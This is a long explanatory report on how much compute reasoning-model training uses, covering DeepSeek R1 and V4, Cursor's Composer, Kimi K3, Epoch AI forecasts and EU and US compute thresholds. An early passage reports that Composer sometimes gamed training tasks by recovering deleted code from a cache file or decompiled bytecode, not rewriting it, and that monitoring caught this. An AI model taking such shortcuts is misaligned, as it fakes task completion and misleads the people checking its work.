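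Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains why such training takes so much compute. A rollout on a real codebase can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with the several thousand that R1-Zero averaged. A single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which of several hundred actions was the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trains the model to give, without the hint, probabilities closer to those it gave with the hint.

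Supplying harder tasks also adds to the expense of training. Composer began to solve most of its training problems during the run, and a model learns little in GRPO-style training from problems it always solves. Cursor therefore created harder tasks as the run went on, with 25 times as many synthetic ones as for Composer 2. In one kind, a model deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rewrite it so that the program's tests pass. Composer sometimes recovered the deleted code instead. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and found the signature of a deleted function there, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools, but the rollouts still used as much compute as those that solved the task as intended.

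### Two small developers' accounts

Two technical papers from autumn 2026 list GPU-hours for each training stage, which the large laboratories do not. Both describe existing models that a team adapted to particular languages through further pretraining.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. Including failed attempts, reinforcement learning took 2,472 GPU-hours.

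The same paper directly measures how much training time goes to generating rollouts, which had to be inferred for R1. In the larger model's run, the median step lasted 889 seconds, of which generating rollouts took 770. The rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384, and waiting for them took most of the time. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used less compute, checking the answers took only 0.003 hours over 150 steps.

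*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports almost the opposite division of compute. Continued pretraining took about 35,000 hours on H200 chips and supervised fine-tuning about 17,000. The reinforcement-learning run behind the released model took 763 hours, or 1.4% of the listed total, and only 40 steps. The total excludes tests, discarded runs, repeated attempts and experimental branches.

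Reinforcement learning thus took 84% of the added compute in one project and about 1% in the other. The Indic team did far more continued pretraining and imitation, and neither list includes the base model's original pretraining. The shares therefore reflect each team's starting point more than how much reinforcement learning a reasoning model needs.

### The figures side by side

| Date | Model and developer | Amount and unit | Share of pretraining | Disclosed or estimated |
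|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 147,000 H800-hours, all added training | 5.5% of GPU-hours, under 1% of FLOP | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | 10 times o1 | Unknown | Read from OpenAI's chart |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia | 140,000 H100-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed settings |
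| July 2025 | Grok 4, xAI | 10 times Grok 3 | About 100% | Disclosed, unit not stated |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5, Cursor | 20 times Composer 1 | Over 100%, all post-training | Disclosed, known second-hand |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5, Cursor | About 85% of total compute, including continued pretraining | Up to about 570% | Accounts differ |
| September 2026 | CantoneseLLM v2 | 1,697 GPU-hours | 5.2 times all other added training | Disclosed |
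| October 2026 | Indic model | 763 H200-hours | 2.2% of continued pretraining | Disclosed |

The percentages use different baselines. Those for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra compare a run with the full pretraining of a large model, while the last two compare a run with a short extension of another developer's pretraining. The table omits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026.

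### Separate specialists in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main generation, V4, on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek pretrained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, respectively. The short formula gives a pretraining compute of about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro, three times V3's figure, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash, about a quarter less than V3's.

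DeepSeek trained R1 as a single model that learned everything in one sequence of stages. For V4, it first trained a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming, following instructions and work as an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning on examples from its own area, then reinforcement learning with GRPO at settings close to those of DeepSeek's earlier models. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of effort, with different penalties for long answers, whereas R1-Zero's rollouts grew freely up to a cap.

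A second stage merges the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The distillation that produced R1's smaller siblings had the student copy finished answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own answer, and at every token the training compares the student's probabilities with those of the specialist for that kind of question. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists and minimized this sum:

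L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in GRPO's objective and here measures how far the student is from the specialist.

Suppose that at some point in an answer only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, and training lowers it by moving the student towards 90%. To save computation, earlier work often estimated the divergence using only the token the student wrote. Here that gives a score of +0.41 for the first token and −1.39 for the second. The scores average to the correct value of −0.31 (the divergence with its sign reversed), but each one is far from it. DeepSeek found that such noise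 often made training unstable, so it compared the probabilities of the full vocabulary at every position, despite the extra computation.

Such corrections at every token provide much more information than the single reward that reinforcement learning gives for a rollout of thousands of tokens. But distillation can only transfer abilities that a specialist model already has, so the compute-heavy search for rewards has to happen beforehand in the specialists' own runs. DeepSeek used distillation to replace a stage that trained one model on all kinds of reward at once. It reports that merging the specialists this way largely avoided the performance loss common with such mixed training and with averaging the parameters of several models.

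DeepSeek also dropped the separate reward models that had scored R1's general answers. For tasks that no program can check, the model in training now judges answers itself against a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. This removes a second network the size of the main one, and DeepSeek says the method needs few human labels.

This design makes reasoning-training compute harder to define. R1 had essentially two reinforcement-learning lineages, while V4 has a run for each specialist, followed by a merging stage that is not reinforcement learning but depends on those runs. If ten specialists each took as many GPU-hours as R1's whole training, the total would be about 1.5 million, more than half of what V3's pretraining took. This is an illustration, not an estimate for V4. Counting only the final model's own training would miss nearly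 all of this compute.

Moonshot AI chose a similar design for Kimi K3, which it introduced in July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* (2026) calls the model the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three areas (general, programming and agent work) and three levels of effort, and distilled them into a single model. During training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run programs safely. This is ten times R1-Zero's number of rollouts, but the two counts cannot be compared directly because some sandboxes were used for evaluation and one rollout may use several.

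DeepSeek built a comparable system that can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once in a single cluster, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If a training step stops partway, the system replays the recorded results of the model's earlier actions instead of carrying them out again. CPUs do much of this work, so GPU-hours include it only as time the GPUs spend waiting.

### Flash overtakes Pro

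On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with a final version, V4-Flash-0731. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the new version scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests of economically useful work run by the evaluator Artificial Analysis. The preview had scored 40 and V4-Pro 44. The new score was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and seven behind Kimi K3. The final version had the same architecture and number of parameters as the preview, and DeepSeek attributed the improvement largely to a new round of fine-tuning.

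The gains were largest in agent work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, Flash's score rose from 61.8% to 82.7%. On a test of multi-step customer service in banking, its score rose by about eight points, to 31.1%.

Pro's pretraining took about four times as much compute as Flash's, and its base model was stronger on nearly every test that DeepSeek published. On obscure facts, Pro's base model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly and Flash's 30.1%. Yet three more months of work on Flash's post-training more than made up the difference on the Intelligence Index. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pro, because its score of 44 came from its April post-training. Better post-training raised scores more on these tasks than a fourfold difference in pretraining compute did, but Pro might catch up with the same post-training. The gap in factual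 recall probably remains, since fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts.

DeepSeek did not explain how the new fine-tuning differed from the old. The gain may have come from more reinforcement learning, better training tasks or better specialist models to distill. Flash-0731 is therefore good evidence that post-training could still improve a model in 2026, but not of how much compute each point of improvement took.

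### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if developers kept multiplying reasoning-training compute by ten every few months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow. Epoch AI also cautioned that developers might run out of suitable problems, that the training might not carry over to fields without checkable answers, and that experiments might cost far more than the final run.

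The date when reasoning-training compute catches up with the frontier depends on the estimate for R1. If reasoning-training compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year while frontier compute grows fourfold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 250. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 and a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap closes in eleven months, in April 2026. Starting from 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, the high estimate based on DeepSeek's disclosed settings, it closes in eighteen months, in November 2026. Measured in GPU-hours, the gap closes in about fourteen months, because 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed of V3's pretraining takes about 81 million GPU-hours, 550 times R1's total.

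xAI announced that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had reached pretraining scale only two months after the forecast. On a plain reading, one frontier laboratory got there ten months early. Cursor's Composer 1.5 passed the same mark in early 2026, but against the pretraining of its own base model, which was probably well below the largest runs of the time.

The share of training compute that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning is less clear. SemiAnalysis wrote that the company had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains had come only from post-training and reinforcement-learning compute. This is consistent with a rapid increase in reinforcement-learning compute but doesn't show its share of the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) noted that until recently most language models had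 used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. It repeated the warning that post-training could not keep growing at its current pace for much more than a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) said that reinforcement learning had been a small fraction of the total training cost at the time of o1 and o3, and that public data on its scaling was limited.

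The other half of the forecast, a slowdown in compute growth, must have come true, because no laboratory can have kept increasing its reasoning-training compute tenfold every four months. From May 2025 to December 2026, that pace would have multiplied compute by about 56,000, taking reasoning training from 6 × 10²³ FLOP to more than 3 × 10²⁸, nearly forty times what a frontier growing fourfold a year would have reached. Budgets are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although that money also pays for serving customers.

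The forecast therefore holds up well for xAI and remains plausible but unconfirmed for the other frontier laboratories. Epoch AI also suggested that progress might slow once the easy scaling was over. V4-Flash-0731 offers little support for this, having gained ten points on the Intelligence Index in about three months. However, the model was some way behind the frontier and could have been catching up, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute the gain took. Moonshot AI is looking to larger models for the next gains. According to GenAI Assembling, the company argues that open models have moved fast on reinforcement learning and long answers but have hardly grown in size. Its Kimi K3 therefore uses 104 billion parameters for each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro.

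### Final runs as a share of research compute

All the figures so far are for runs that led to a released model, which account for a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
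|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later to estimate the models' training costs. The figures for OpenAI are outside estimates. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which gives about 90 million to 400 million GPU-hours.

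MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, which would put all three companies' shares close together. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

These percentages combine pretraining and post-training, so they do not show how a company divides its final runs between the two. They also measure spending, not FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably larger than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, through waiting, crashes and debugging, than a carefully prepared final run does. This is less certain for reinforcement learning, where even a final run can use its chips poorly, as R1-Zero's did.

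The compute used for a model's final training run can also fall while the compute used for research rises. Epoch AI concluded in its article on GPT-5 that the model had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Scaling up post-training requires many trials to find which tasks and rewards work, and each trial uses more compute on a larger model. On a smaller scale, CantoneseLLM v2 used 775 GPU-hours on failed attempts and 1,697 on successful ones.

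The boundary between research and the final run also depends partly on accounting choices. DeepSeek's V4 specialists could count as part of the final run, because the released model learned from them, or as research, because the company never released them. There are ten or more specialists, so this choice could change the reported share considerably.

Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to spend a larger part of their budgets on final runs, because they can skip some research by reading published methods, learning from a rival's success that something is possible, or training on a rival's output. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai does not, since the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the matter. In any case, a follower's total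 leaves out research that someone else paid for.

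## Why estimates from pretraining compute miss such jumps

An outsider can estimate a model's ability from its training compute by fitting a line through older models with known compute and scores, then using the line to predict a score from the new model's total FLOP. For R1, this method misses nearly all of the improvement over V3.

### Working the estimate for R1

Epoch AI has fitted such a line for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Below about 10²⁴ FLOP, most models barely beat chance, and some score worse than chance because they misunderstand the question format. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest MATH problems it rises by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

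Multiplying compute by a factor x therefore adds 12 × log₁₀ x points on GPQA. R1's added training took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining:

12 × log₁₀ 1.055 ≈ 12 × 0.023 ≈ 0.28 points

R1 scored 12.4 points higher than V3, more than forty times the predicted gain. The line uses FLOP rather than GPU-hours, and in FLOP the addition was at most about 0.8%, which predicts a gain of 0.04 points. Even Epoch AI's early overestimate of 20% would have predicted less than one point. A better count of R1's compute would not have helped, because any addition that is small next to pretraining barely changes the position on a logarithmic axis.

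V3 was already far above the line before DeepSeek made R1 from its base model. In Epoch AI's data, Databricks' DBRX used 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 30%, and Google's Gemma 2 27B used 2.1 × 10²⁴ and scored 35%. V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scored 59.1%. DeepSeek and Epoch AI ran separate tests, which could account for a few points of the gap but hardly for 25. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B used about twice V3's compute but does much worse, and credits the difference to V3's better algorithms.

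The older models don't follow the line closely either. GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with a twentieth of that.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this kind of calculation around. They asked how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as a technique applied after pretraining, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Their method has four steps:

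1. Train a model with compute C, in the most efficient way, and measure its score.
2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the pretraining compute at which the model would reach the new score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

At 12 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, R1's gain of 12.4 points on GPQA is equivalent to 12.4 / 12, or 1.03, tenfold increases, so C′/C is 10^1.03, or about 11. DeepSeek would have had to pretrain V3 with about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the same score by pretraining alone. The ratio is sensitive to the slope, and would be 6 at 16 points per tenfold increase and 35 at 8 points.

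| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as share of pretraining | Cost per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged | Davidson and colleagues |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times | Davidson and colleagues |
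| Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times | Davidson and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged | Davidson and colleagues |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged | Davidson and colleagues |
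| o1 compared with GPT-4o | About 9 on GPQA | Probably under 20% | Higher, because answers are longer | Epoch AI |
| R1 compared with V3 | About 11 on GPQA | Under 1% of FLOP | Perhaps 25 times on competition mathematics | Calculated here |

R1's gain is not unusual in size. More than a year before R1, Davidson and colleagues reported that most of the techniques they studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. They expected developers to keep finding and combining such techniques.

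Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain must be more than 20. Comparing R1 with a larger model in this way is misleading. R1 beats Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11.5 times V3's compute and scored 51% in Epoch AI's tests, but V3 also beats it without any of R1's training. The comparison would count everything DeepSeek did better than Meta in pretraining as a gain from reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues define the gain relative to one family of models for this reason.

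Epoch AI estimated o1's gain using only OpenAI's models. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided by GPT-4o's compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, it got values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. It did not make an estimate for DeepSeek, which had released too few models to fit a curve. The figure of 11 above uses a slope from many companies' models, so its agreement with the estimates for o1 and Claude is only weak support.

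Epoch AI also points out a likely bias. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so a fit against compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. This makes the fitted slope too steep and the compute-equivalent gain too small. The same objection applies to the 12-point slope.

R1's gain of 11 on GPQA does not make it as good overall as a V3 pretrained with eleven times the compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that post-training techniques often help in one area, while more pretraining helps across many. A larger V3 would probably have learned more facts, whereas R1 gained only about five points on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

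### What the total doesn't show

The line was fitted to models that got nearly all their training in pretraining. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for o1, so its data did not include the best-known reasoning model. The line's slope measures the gain from ten times as much pretraining, combined with the post-training of the time. Epoch AI later found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, so R1 was not an isolated case.

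Such a line also goes out of date even if no new kind of training appears. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates that the least compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. If that rate, 1.76 tenfold steps a year, held for GPQA, a line fitted a year earlier would predict scores about 21 points too low. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights for different capability levels, but a much slower rate would still make a forecast inaccurate within a year or two.

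The same amount of pretraining compute can also produce models of different quality. Magic, a company building coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. It compared how well the models predicted unseen text, including private code and recent research papers. The reduction in compute was 48-fold on code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked mathematics. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, predicted text better than every open base model.

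A FLOP total also doesn't show what the operations were for. DeepSeek could have used R1's extra 0.8% of compute to train V3 on about 120 billion more tokens of web text. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, this would have reduced V3's loss by about 0.04%. DeepSeek instead produced R1 by using that compute mostly on checked answers to hard problems.

Training totals leave out some of the compute that affects results. On competition problems, R1's long answers take perhaps 25 times as many operations as V3's, and a training total includes none of them. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked answers from o3-mini, but Phi-4-reasoning's total omits the compute OpenAI used for o3-mini. Training totals also omit the experiments developers ran to find a good recipe. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that these experiments and other research cost several times as much as the final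 runs.

### What the law counts

Legislators face the same problem when they use total compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Their definitions of training compute differ in ways that matter for reasoning models.

The EU's definition of training compute comes from the AI Act and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. Developers generally have to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and any other operations that update the parameters. A developer that generates private synthetic data must also count the samples it discards, so if it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. This rule covers reinforcement learning well, because the wrong rollouts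 count too.

The Commission lets developers leave out several things:

- public synthetic data
- model evaluations
- failed experiments whose results the developer throws away
- the training of reward models and value models
- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation

R1 is hard to classify under the exemption for parent models because it was trained on text generated by R1-Zero and an intermediate model but inherited neither model's parameters. A developer could argue that both were parent models and that only the last round of reinforcement learning counts. The Commission could reply that it treats all of a developer's later work on a pretrained model as part of the same model. All the added training was under 1% of V3's FLOP, so the answer makes no practical difference for R1.

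Pretraining V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. DeepSeek then trained specialist models with reinforcement learning and distilled them into the final model. Whether that reinforcement learning counts could decide which side of the threshold V4-Pro falls on. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, ten times the gap.

Under a separate rule, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A third of V3's compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about forty times the high estimate for R1. If another company had trained V3-Base exactly as DeepSeek did, it would have fallen far below the threshold while doubling the model's AIME score. Cursor's Composer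 2.5 would be far above the threshold if the company really used more than five times the base model's compute.

The Commission chose one third because it expects a change that large to make a significant difference to the model. R1 is a clear case of a much smaller change doing so. But the one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. R1's training arguably made such a change.

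The rule has an odd fallback when a company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. The threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². If V3's compute had been unknown, the threshold for a company repeating R1's training would have dropped from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², slightly above the high estimate of 2.8 × 10²².

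California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same threshold and added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's.

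| Rule | Line | What counts | V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumed high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, but not the training of parent or reward models | Both about a third of the line |
| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | Training by the company that modifies the model | R1's added training under 1%, if another company had done it |
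| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Both about a thirtieth |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training compute, with a separate test for distilled models | Both about a thirtieth |

The European Commission asks developers who cross its compute threshold to report their compute to two significant figures. By the short formula, V3's pretraining took 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's training brings the total to 3.31 × 10²⁴. Both round to 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the reported figures for V3 and R1 would be the same.

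### Whether a compute line still works as a filter

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds, arguing that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can check it. They wanted regulators to use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide what safety measures a model needs. The same year, Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the thresholds governments had adopted were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

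R1 is good evidence for Hooker's position. It matched o1 in mathematics and science with a third of the compute at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above that threshold but scored less than half as much as R1 on GPQA. Moving the threshold would not separate V3 from R1, because their total compute is almost the same.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. If V3 deserved one, that review would have included whatever DeepSeek built on it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But somebody has to test the model first, and the threshold was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

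Lowering the threshold would cover more models like R1, but also more of the less capable ones. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered both R1 and Llama 3 70B, which scored 38% on GPQA. If other developers match Magic's efficiency, the threshold would have to fall to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to cover a base model as good as V4-Pro's. The Commission already treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so a threshold near that level would put nearly every general-purpose model in the category meant for the most advanced ones.

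Regulators are also under pressure to raise the compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators. The decision became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

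Estimates from pretraining compute also miss compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, it lists four ways a developer could stay under a training threshold and still have a frontier model: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute than usual on each answer. In its example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ for one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of 100, at the top of Epoch AI's range for Claude. The paper would still keep thresholds to identify potentially capable models during training.

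California's legislators seem to have expected something similar. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they warn that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

The evidence favors keeping a compute threshold as an easy way to find the largest projects, provided that nobody assumes a model below it is weak. To judge how capable a model is, regulators need to test what it can do.

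### Whether total compute becomes informative again

R1's reinforcement learning used too little compute to noticeably change its total training compute. Developers have since used far more for reinforcement learning, and xAI says it reached the scale of pretraining with Grok 4. One might therefore hope that total compute will predict capability again.

The arithmetic partly supports this. The table extends Ord's calculations for a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, with pretraining unchanged, by applying Epoch AI's slope of 12 points on GPQA.

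| Reinforcement learning before the increase, as share of pretraining | Total compute grows by a factor of | Gain the line predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (R1, high estimate) | 1.07 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 points |
| 100% | 5.5 | 8.9 points |
| 500% | 8.5 | 11.2 points |

More reinforcement learning noticeably increases total compute once its share is large. But the slope comes from the pretraining era, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute may not add the same 12 points.

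Within one company's models, reasoning gains can be predicted from the amount of reasoning training. OpenAI's charts plotted results against reasoning-training compute, and Epoch AI notes a similar, roughly straight line when DeepSeek's results are plotted against the logarithm of training steps. These trends predicted results for the same recipe at a larger scale. Total compute would not have predicted them, because reasoning training was a tiny part of the total in the early versions of o1.

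Total training compute has been a less reliable guide to which of two models is stronger. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Ranking V4-Flash and V4-Pro by total training compute would also have given the wrong order on the Intelligence Index after Flash's new post-training in July 2026.

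Two models with the same total compute can also devote different shares of it to reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments described earlier, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew, and developers who choose a poor split will get less from the same FLOP. Distillation also makes totals less comparable, because a student's total omits the compute used to train its teacher. Total compute is therefore likely to regain some value for comparing successive models from one developer with a stable training recipe, but probably not much for comparing different developers, which is what a regulator needs.

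### Testing at more than one compute budget

Regulators could measure capability directly, but test results depend on how much compute the model may use for each task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) argues that this dependence has changed since R1.

Tillman uses the term compute extrapolation for a model's ability to keep improving when it gets far more compute for a task than it ever used in training. A model without this ability, trained with answers of up to 100,000 tokens, would gain nothing from a budget of a million. Tillman puts o1 and R1 in this group and thinks that laboratories began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. R1-Zero fits this account, since its AIME score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length cap during training.

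A single very long training task would distort this definition, so Tillman measures from a level N. Tasks that each used at most N make up 99% of the training compute. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves until it uses 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.
- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would have given. If a model scores 60% at N, the trend points to 80% at ten times N, and the model actually reaches 70%, the slope is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5.

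Tillman expects both numbers to differ between fields and to be higher where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and hacking. Tillman also expects them to improve as models get better at managing long records of their own work and working in groups.

A test that allowed R1 65,536 tokens, the highest cap in R1-Zero's training, would probably have come close to measuring the best the model could do in one attempt. But if a model can extrapolate to reasoning longer than it did in training, a test at any fixed budget gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Someone with more money than the tester could run the same model for a hundred times as long and get a better result. Tillman concludes that this makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

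Testers can run the same tasks at several budgets, including some well above N, and report the score at each. They would also need to test each dangerous field separately and vary the number of agents working together, because using more agents also uses more compute. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they test, they should say so. Because later techniques may improve a model after testing, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers would apply protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one they consider hazardous. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is a reason to make the buffer larger.

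Tillman acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much compute models used per task in training, so they can't calculate N or tell whether a test has gone beyond it.

### What a useful declaration would list

Developers could easily supply the missing information if they recorded it during development. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies may not disclose or even track the exact compute they use in training, and it recommends including inference in any measure of performance. When a developer contests its classification, the European Commission already strongly advises including more than total compute, such as the model's architecture, parameter count, training techniques, expected tool use, and actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also accepts forecasts from scaling analyses, but a forecast for R1 based on pretraining alone would have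 been badly wrong.

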